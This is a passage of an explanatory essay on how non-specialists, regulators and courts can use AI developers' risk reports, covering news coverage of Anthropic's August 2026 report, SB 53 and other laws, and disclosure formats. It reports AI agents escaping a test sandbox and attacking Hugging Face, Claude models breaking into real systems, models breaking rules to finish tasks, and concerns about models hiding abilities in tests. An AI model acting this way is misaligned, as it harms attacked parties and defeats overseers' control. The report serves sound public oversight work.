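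Once somebody explains this, a non-specialist can understand it and ask good questions, such as how many records there are for each of the 50 that a person reads, and whether the discarded problems are random or share something a model could exploit. Mowshowitz asks the second question too, and thinks random losses would probably be acceptable but a predictable pattern would be a real problem. Plain writing would let more people ask these questions, but they would need access to the records to answer them.

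Plain writing can do harm if it makes an untested claim sound settled. "Our monitors would catch a dangerous model" is easier to read than Anthropic's chain of sub-claims, but it leaves out the points where the argument might fail. Anyone simplifying the argument has to keep the doubts and say which claims an outsider has checked.

### How the August report reached the public

Most people who heard about the August report heard about it from the news. Axios led with Model 2, the internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release, and with the higher misalignment rating. SiliconANGLE also led with Model 2, as did a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *刚刚，Anthropic报告泄露Model 2，比Mythos 5更强的内部模型* (2026), which called the model the most eye-catching item. In the financial press, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) led with the faster pace of AI research. The Next Web led with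 the missing filters on contractors' conversations.

The table compares four news stories, including SC Media's short item *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), with Mowshowitz's much longer commentary.

| Topic | Axios | SiliconANGLE | SC Media | The Next Web | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
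| Higher misalignment rating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eleven months without weapons filters | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change to February's weapons rating | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training that exposed models' reasoning to grading | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agents running unmonitored with sensitive access | No | No | No | No | Yes |

All four news stories covered the new model and the changed rating, which are easy to explain in a headline. None mentioned that models' reasoning had been exposed to grading, which is harder to explain but weakens evidence that much of the misalignment argument relies on. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates that this affected 5.1 per cent of the relevant training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, compared with 0.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

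Some specialists quickly picked out the less obvious disclosures. A security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), posted the day after the report came out, reported both the gap in the filters and the change to February's verdict. But readers have to know that the blog exists, and people who follow security blogs are not typical of those who bear the risk.

Some mistakes were also repeated by other outlets. Besides confusing the threat models, SiliconANGLE dated Anthropic's disclosure of the break-ins by its models to June, but Anthropic published that disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July. SC Media summarised the SiliconANGLE story three days after it appeared and repeated both errors. A careful reader who compared the two stories might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

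Motives are easy to get wrong as well. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) says that Anthropic would not release Model 2 because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. But Anthropic had told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The page warns that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views, but the name of an intergovernmental organisation still lends the summary weight.

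Coverage of an earlier document, Anthropic's February sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, shows how qualifications disappear. The report described tests in which models had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quoted that qualification in the story but not in the headline. NDTV wrote in *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* that the model had "assisted in developing chemical weapons", though it also quoted the original sentence further down. Someone who read only the headlines could think that Claude had helped make a real weapon.

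Axios also reported the overall risk as "low, but not negligible", but Anthropic had rated it "very low but not negligible". A reader who relied on that story would have seen no change in August, when Anthropic raised its rating to "low".

These stories show that what a person learns from a risk report depends heavily on which story they read. Journalists don't necessarily do a poor job in general, since The Next Web explained the gap in the filters clearly and Axios obtained an explanation of Model 2 from the company.

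### What people expect and whom they trust

Non-specialists who read these documents also have different expectations of AI from the people who write them. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (16 October 2026) reports August surveys of the company's staff and of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public.

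That gap matters because much of a risk report is about what may happen soon. Anthropic's specialists can assume that a model able to replace their own researchers could come soon, and go straight to the details of the threshold. A reader who thinks such a model is decades away may see the whole section as science fiction, even if it is clearly written. A report for the public therefore needs to argue that the model could come soon, as well as argue for its conclusions. Anthropic's staff may be wrong about the timing, and they have a stake in the company's success.

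For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts over the following weeks. Among the public, 59 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The share among experts was almost as high, at 55 per cent, even though 56 per cent of them expected AI's effects on the country over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

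The experts' answers suggest that knowing more about AI would not by itself make people trust developers. Distrustful readers are more likely to believe that a risk is low if someone they trust checks the rating than if the company explains it better.

### Documents that serve people who never read them

There is a good argument that most people don't need to understand risk reports, and citizens are not all going to spend ten hours or more a year on one company's reports. Few shareholders read a company's full accounts, but the others still benefit because auditors check the figures, analysts interpret them and journalists report the surprises. Risk reports could protect people in the same way, with specialists finding weak arguments, reporters explaining why they matter, and regulators or customers acting in response. The Royal Society accepted a similar division of labour for science.

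Relying on others to read the reports has worked to some extent for non-specialists. METR's account of the redactions in its November assessment led a British parliamentary committee to question Anthropic, and the members' constituents could benefit from the questions without reading the assessment. Anthropic answered but declined to hand over the withheld evidence, so no one new could check the claim.

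For the argument to hold, the specialists must be able to see the evidence, be free to criticise the company and finish in time for their findings to make a difference. Timing was a weakness in 2026. News stories about the August report began appearing on 14 August, the day it was published. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the misalignment section 67 days later. METR published its review of the section on automated research 83 days after the report came out and 113 days after the report's coverage date. The scaling policy asks reviewers for public comments within 30 days when a review is compulsory, but these reviews were voluntary.

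Journalists need enough time and knowledge to look beyond the headline rating, and readers need a way to find corrections. The comparison with company accounts is weakest here, because auditors work to common standards and reporters can rely on fixed definitions of terms such as "revenue". Anthropic's risk ratings have no such standards or definitions, so an error can pass more easily from one story to the next.

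Somebody also has to ask the questions that affected people would ask. Specialists want to know whether the argument is sound, and investors want to know whether the company's products will be delayed. Affected people might want to know what Anthropic would do if a contractor had misused an unfiltered model, who would warn the public and how quickly. An expert can write a technically excellent review of a risk report without raising such questions, because neither the company nor the policy requires the reviewer to consult affected people.

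## What a person can do with what the documents say

Anyone who finds a false statement or a broken promise in a developer's safety documents can complain, but few people outside government can force the developer to answer. The laws on frontier AI leave enforcement almost entirely to public authorities. Consumer and securities laws let some private individuals sue, mainly those who have lost money.

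The table shows each route from noticing a breach to a penalty. The laws in the last three rows also apply to other industries.

| Route | Who could notice a breach | Where to complain | Who can enforce | Maximum penalty | Can an individual sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Anyone, in published documents; staff and the state, in the rest | Office of Emergency Services (incidents); Attorney General | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No, except employees who suffer retaliation |
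| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Anyone, in published documents; a new state office, in the rest | Attorney General | Attorney General; the state office, for missing filings | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
| Illinois: SB 315, from January 2027 | Anyone, in published documents; auditors, from 2028 | Attorney General | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
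| EU: Code of Practice and AI Act | Mainly the EU's AI Office | AI Office | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| US: Federal Trade Commission Act | Anyone, in public claims | Federal Trade Commission | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | No |
| California: unfair competition law | Anyone, in public claims | Attorney General | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | $2,500 per violation, for prosecutors only | Yes, if they lost money or property |
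| US: securities law | Investors, analysts, staff | Securities and Exchange Commission | The commission; investors | Investors' losses, plus fines | Yes, if they traded the shares |

### California's SB 53

California's law took effect in January 2026. Its full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The main duties apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but they don't have to list everything that changed.

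With each new model, developers covered by the law must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also give people a way to contact them, so anyone can send a precise question about a published claim, though the law doesn't require the developer to answer.

The Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, can seek a penalty from a company that does any of the following:

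- fails to publish or send a required document
- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its own framework
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk or about whether it follows its framework

A broken promise and a false statement can have different consequences. Anthropic keeps its legal framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP may not violate the framework. The ban on false statements is wider and could cover a misleading claim about safeguards in the RSP or a risk report, even though Anthropic publishes both voluntarily.

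The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. For example, Anthropic did not know about the gap in its filters when it published its February weapons rating. An Attorney General challenging the rating would probably have to argue that Anthropic acted unreasonably by not checking.

Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The definition of an incident is narrow. Most kinds involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. One kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this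 happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year.

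To protect trade secrets or security, a company may redact what it publishes under SB 53, but it must keep the full text for five years. A state investigator could therefore ask for it later. It is less clear whether the duty to keep the full text covers a voluntary risk report.

Employees have the strongest individual rights. Those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents can report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, employees can sue if the company violates their rights and can recover their legal costs. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the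 company's action against them, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

These protections do not cover employees who go to the press, or any contractors. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators removed contractors from the bill and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A contractor who noticed an unfiltered Claude model answering dangerous questions would have had no protection under this part of the law.

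### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 but has stricter wording in places. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each required subject (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*), while SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but dropped audits and whistleblower protections from the final text.

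The penalties also fell during the negotiations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the original maximums as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present figures. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive developers' filings and reports. It can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, which covers matters such as the company's ownership. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* confirms that the act gives individuals no right to sue.

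Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law and its whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit requirements start a year later. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a technology vendor's summary, indicates that developers must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted report within 30 days.

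An auditor who examines working systems as well as written procedures could catch failures that no reader of the documents could. The audit is also compulsory, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can only confirm that the company kept its promises, even if those promises were weak.

### The European Union

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office each update to their framework, as Zhu notes. They also send it a safety and security report on each model. Williams and Freund think these reports contain broadly the same kind of information as Anthropic's risk reports.

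The public receives much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive material. A European citizen might therefore be unable to see a broken promise that the AI Office could spot at once. The AI Act gives companies that build products on a model a formal right to complain about its developer. Other people can write to the AI Office, but they cannot sue a developer under the code.

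European fines can be far larger than American ones because they rise with turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that SB 53's main duties cover.

### Consumer protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. Under its policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices. A false promise to keep conversations private would easily meet this test. To act against a false claim about catastrophic risk, the FTC would have to show that the claim could influence someone who mainly wanted help with writing or code, which would be easier if the developer marketed itself on safety.

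Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* refers to reports on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the subpoenas in October. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiries do not establish that either company broke the law, but the FTC can compel answers that a member of the public could only ask for.

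Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, though the agency does not resolve individual cases. When it finds deception, it usually first obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company breaks that order.

State consumer laws offer more legal options. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. In New York, individuals can sue over deceptive practices, although Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* notes that only the Attorney General can sue over unfair or abusive ones. The RAISE Act leaves these rights to sue in place.

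In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they cannot control, and seeks a court order against them. The law allows private suits only by those who have lost money or property, which could be an obstacle for plaintiffs concerned mainly with a future catastrophe. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty in SB 53, but that statute also says it does not limit other legal remedies, so it is unclear whether a private plaintiff could base an unfair competition claim on a breach of SB 53.

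### Securities law

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 created a large group of people who can sue over what the company writes. A company that offers shares to the public must describe the main risks to investors in a registration statement. If the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, people who bought those shares can sue without proving that the company meant to mislead them. For example, an investor who bought a share at an offering price of $100 and sues when it is worth $70 could claim up to $30, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause.

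Investors read risk reports as well as registration statements. Since the offering, an investor could also sue over a false risk report under the general ban on securities fraud. The investor would have to prove that Anthropic knew the report was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused a loss.

Comparing a company's risk reports with its filings for investors is useful even for people who own no shares. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This doesn't contradict the "low" rating in the August risk report, because an unlikely event can still be enormously costly. But if Anthropic told investors that a safeguard might not work and told the public that it did work, anyone could send both statements to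 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings.

Securities law protects investors from misleading information, so a company that plainly warns of a catastrophe may have done all that its shareholders can demand. Securities law does not protect other people from the risk itself, and someone who is harmed by a model but owns no shares has no claim under it. California's SB 53, by contrast, does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

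### Two allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, the nonprofit that also tracks changes to AI policies, made the first well-known allegation under SB 53. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that the rating required special safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

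OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI believed the model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests.

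The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out the autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, the company should have fixed it before the release. The second argument is stronger, because a commitment is very hard to break if the developer can settle its ambiguities in its own favour on the day it releases a model.

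The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December no regulator appeared to have announced a finding, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's interpretation was acceptable. The complainants found a possible breach by reading two public documents, but they had no right to a decision on it.

A second allegation has gone much further. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

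KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody had died or been injured and the law excludes this kind of safety test. The exclusion may be narrower than that, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Even if the exclusion does not apply, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the models had deceived it to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, which outsiders would find hard to establish. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thought it was strong but that the work was not finished.

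State officials used other powers. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

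The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law on its first page. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its agents under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

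If Bonta wins, the penalties could exceed those under SB 53. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But courts have some freedom in how they count violations, and the total could be very large if they count each person a statement misled. Bonta also wants a court order, which might change OpenAI's testing more than a fine would.

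No court had ruled on these allegations by early December, but the case already shows how hard it is to obtain evidence. A private person would have had even less than Bonta, who alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex rested on documents alone and has led to no public action. In the Hugging Face case, however, a victim had suffered an attack, and OpenAI's earlier assurances then became evidence against the company. Two cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that saving dated copies of a developer's promises may be worthwhile even when nobody will act on them yet.

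### Employees, customers, journalists and voters

Employees can act before any harm occurs, and they know whether the published account is true. They can raise a concern internally, report it to the state or refuse to do the work. Their public statements can also help others, as when Bonta's complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The main weakness is that employees may depend on the company for their income, shares or right to remain in the country, and legal protection after retaliation does not remove the fear of it.

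Business customers can make a voluntary promise enforceable by writing it into a contract. For example, a hospital could require a developer to tell it within a day if a safeguard stops working, and could end the contract if the developer doesn't. Large buyers have the bargaining power to get such terms. An individual subscriber can usually only cancel, which costs the developer little unless many people do it at once, and people affected by a model they don't use can't do even that.

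Companies often answer journalists' questions, though journalists cannot compel them to. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI explained on the record how it interpreted its framework and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The Next Web's article on the missing weapons filters brought a disclosure deep in a risk report to a wider audience. A reader who can show a reporter a specific discrepancy between two texts is more likely to interest them than one with a general suspicion.

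The three state laws rely mainly on attorneys general for enforcement, and all three states elect theirs, so voters matter more than usual here. Voters can ask candidates whether they would investigate a developer that broke its own framework. The California Attorney General's Office has also used powers unrelated to AI law. OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure in 2025, and the office says in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

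Voters also influence legislators, who can change the rules. The Illinois law passed the House unanimously, and the Daily Herald reports that only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Congress can override state laws, however. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have overridden much of state law.

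### Does liability make developers promise less?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework but lets the company write it, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor, under which a company chooses its own safety plan, communicates honestly about it and can change it when necessary.

Some of what developers have done fits this concern. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, criticized Anthropic for being the first company to create a separate, weaker framework for its legal duties. Calvin also says this framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI published its own legal framework three months after the dispute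 over GPT-5.3-Codex. The timing doesn't prove a connection, because OpenAI also had European duties to meet.

Liability cannot explain the whole trend. In October 2024, almost a year before California enacted SB 53, Anthropic had already softened its commitment to pause. The fines are also too small to deter much. If a company has a 10 per cent chance of breaking a promise, and the state would prove the breach half the time, the expected fine is $50,000 at the maximum penalty of $1 million. A developer's lawyers probably worry more about the expense of an investigation, bad publicity and private lawsuits.

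Those lawyers might also discourage candour. The nonprofits' complaint quotes warnings by the companies' executives at length, which gives other executives a reason to say less. Anthropic identified a similar problem in its old scaling policy. As Williams and Freund explain, crossing a threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it penalises false statements about risk, not high ratings.

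The law can require a minimum, which is the usual reply to the worry about weaker promises. SB 53 lists ten subjects that every framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the internal use of models. A developer can't avoid liability by leaving one out, but it can still cover a subject with a vague promise. New York's requirement for detail should make this harder, although regulators and courts have yet to decide how much detail is enough.

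The EU's code goes further by requiring signatories to define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and not to proceed if a model exceeds it. That is closer to a minimum standard of conduct, but each company still proposes its own criteria. Legislators could set the criteria themselves, for example by requiring particular safeguards before anyone releases a model with a given ability. They would then face the problem Anthropic had with its early policies, whose specific controls soon seemed too rigid.

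Under consumer law, a developer that has a weak legal framework but advertises a stronger voluntary policy can still face a claim that its advertising was deceptive. It could reduce that risk by strengthening the framework or weakening the policy, and none of the three state laws stops it from weakening the policy.

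## How to write reports that affected people can use

Complaints and lawsuits start when somebody notices a problem. Few of the people who bear the risks of AI will notice one in a 186-page report, so it matters whether a developer could write something they would use. American law has required companies to give the public certain facts since at least 1906, when Congress made food makers label their ingredients accurately. Researchers have since studied when such requirements work.

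### When disclosure changes what a company does

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who were supposed to use it. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, had earlier described the chain of events that a successful policy needs:

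1. An organisation publishes new information.
2. People notice it, understand it and act differently because of it.
3. The organisation notices and understands their response.
4. The organisation changes its conduct in a way that serves the purpose of the policy.

The chain usually works only if the information is "embedded" in everyday decisions, meaning that it reaches people when and where they already make a choice, in a form they can use. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, adds that people's responses must matter to the organisation and that its managers must understand them. Managers may not understand a cancelled subscription, because they can't tell from it which safeguard worried the customer.

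Disclosure can also change behaviour without doing any good. Nutrition labels, for example, sometimes led dieters to buy low-fat food that was high in calories. Similarly, customers who read that Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" could switch to a developer that publishes no rating, which would reward the less open company.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a standard example of successful disclosure. Restaurants in Los Angeles County must display in their window a grade of A, B or C, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Customers see the grade while they are deciding where to eat, and owners soon see the effect on their takings. Fung and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, which found that restaurants with high grades earned more and those with a C earned less. The study also found that hygiene improved and fewer people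 went to hospital with food-related illness.

The finding about illness did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in 2019 with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. It fell just as much in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the original study is no longer good evidence that they kept people out of hospital.

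Disclosure of hospital errors was less successful from the start. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and recommended telling the public about serious errors. Several states passed disclosure laws, but Fung and colleagues judged them ineffective. Telling an error from an unavoidable complication can take an expert investigation. Few people are present when an error happens, so a hospital that leaves one out of its reports is also hard to catch. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctors, friends or families instead, and many had little choice of hospital.

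Reporting AI risks is more like reporting hospital errors than grading restaurants. Experts disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, most people cannot choose which models others use, and outsiders could not tell that Anthropic's weapons filters were off. A simple grade on a company's website would therefore probably achieve less than a grade in a restaurant window.

### Decisions a risk report could inform

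This research suggests starting with the decisions that readers already have to make. The table gives five examples.

| Person | Decision | What they need to know | What Anthropic's August report offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to let an AI agent read their email or spend their money | How often agents exceed their instructions, and whether the user can undo the damage | Evidence of models breaking rules to finish a task, but no rating of this risk |
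| Worker | Whether to raise a concern about an AI system at work | Which safeguards should be running, and who takes reports | The filter failure, which contractors could compare with what they saw |
| Parent | Whether to let a child use a chatbot | How the chatbot treats children | No rating, because the report covers only catastrophic risks |
| Local official | How much to spend on preparing for an outbreak | How likely an AI-assisted attack is, and over what period | A range of estimates for new biological weapons |
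| Voter | Whether to support a candidate who wants stricter rules | Whether the risk is rising, and how companies compare | The trend at one company |

The parent would save time if the report began with what it leaves out and where to find that information. The official could use the information even if it never changed Anthropic's behaviour, because preparing for an outbreak protects people whatever caused it. Voters can influence developers only slowly, through legislators, so a trend over several reports helps them more than the details of any one.

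### Short summaries

Since 1998, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of a prospectus in plain English, with short sentences, everyday words and active verbs. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found in 2014 that companies' filings became plainer after the rule. They also found that small investors traded more when a company's writing improved, although this doesn't necessarily mean they made better decisions.

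In 2011, John Beshears and colleagues asked people to choose investment funds, and gave some of them full prospectuses and others the regulator's new short version. A summary can save readers time, but this one made no detectable difference to which funds people chose. Even people who would hold the investment for only a month did not avoid funds with sales charges.

The plain-English rule applied to Anthropic's prospectus in November 2026. California's SB 53 does not require plain English in developers' risk summaries, although the people who might be harmed need it as much as investors do.

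Medical research offers more encouraging evidence. European Union law requires the sponsor of a clinical trial to publish a summary for laypeople, normally within a year of the trial's end. The summary has ten fixed headings, including the overall results, the side effects and how common they were, and the sponsor's contact details. In 2015, Nancy Santesso and colleagues tested a related kind of document. They randomly assigned members of the public in five countries to read a summary of the same review of medical evidence in either a new format or the existing one. The new format gave results in numbers and rated the quality of the evidence. Of those who read it, 53 per cent understood the benefits, harms and quality of the evidence, compared with 18 per cent of those who read the existing format. Both summaries were meant to be in plain language, so much of the gain must have come from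 what the new format included and how it was arranged.

A report is also more useful if affected people can read it before a decision is made. Since the 1980s, European law has required environmental assessments of large projects, such as motorways and power stations, to include a non-technical summary. Authorities must consult the public before they approve a project, so residents can read the summary while an objection might still change the outcome. Anthropic's August report, by contrast, described models that the company was already using.

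### A table with the same rows for every company

The drug facts box is a one-page table that shows how people fared with and without a drug. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested it in two randomised trials, published in 2009. All participants saw advertisements for two drugs, but for one group the box replaced the usual small print.

| What people got right | With the box | With the usual small print |
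|---|---|---|
| Recognised that one heartburn drug was a lot more effective than the other | 70% | 8% |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk | 72% | 9% |

These are very large effects, although people in an experiment probably read more carefully than they would at home. The box's figures also came from clinical trials and measured both drugs in the same way, two advantages that AI risk ratings lack.

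A similar table for AI could still be useful. This one uses the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What could happen? | An AI model with wide access tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| How high is the risk? | Low, up from very low in April |
| What does "low" mean in numbers? | Anthropic gives no figure |
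| What is the main reason for the rating? | Anthropic thinks the models are probably poor at hiding what they do |
| What has gone wrong? | Claude models broke into real systems during tests |
| What is still unknown? | Whether the models hide their abilities in tests |
| Who has checked? | METR, which agreed with the rating but doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
| Whom can I ask? | Anthropic's public contact |

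If every developer had to complete this table, readers would see at once which ones had not answered a question. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, would have to give a rating in the second row or leave it blank.

Companies will try to look good in any fixed table. When American manufacturers had to report their toxic pollution, they reduced their total releases, but Fung and colleagues note that some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic. Others changed only their estimation methods or definitions. A developer could similarly narrow its definition of misalignment, as Anthropic did between February and April. The table should therefore also show any change in what a rating covers.

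The table would also not make the ratings comparable, because AI developers, unlike restaurants, choose their own. Until somebody outside the companies applies one definition of "low" to all of them, readers should compare the answers about failures and outside checks and give the ratings little weight.

### Numbers people can argue with

Besides making a word like "low" harder to misread, numbers let people see which assumption they disagree with. Mowshowitz gives the estimates behind Anthropic's view that a catastrophe from new biological weapons is "highly unlikely":

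- Each group that could try to make such a weapon has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of doing so.
- Each attempt has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success.
- If an attempt succeeds, there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that the weapon is used or escapes.

Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per decade for each group. Multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. The overall range he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, is ten times higher at both ends, which would be consistent with about ten groups. A plain summary should state the number of groups, because a reader who thinks there are twenty should roughly double the risk estimate.

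Mowshowitz thinks a large state that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try than Anthropic assumes. If the chance of an attempt were 50 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the top of the range would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10. A reader given only the words "highly unlikely" could not calculate that change.

### A list of what is unknown

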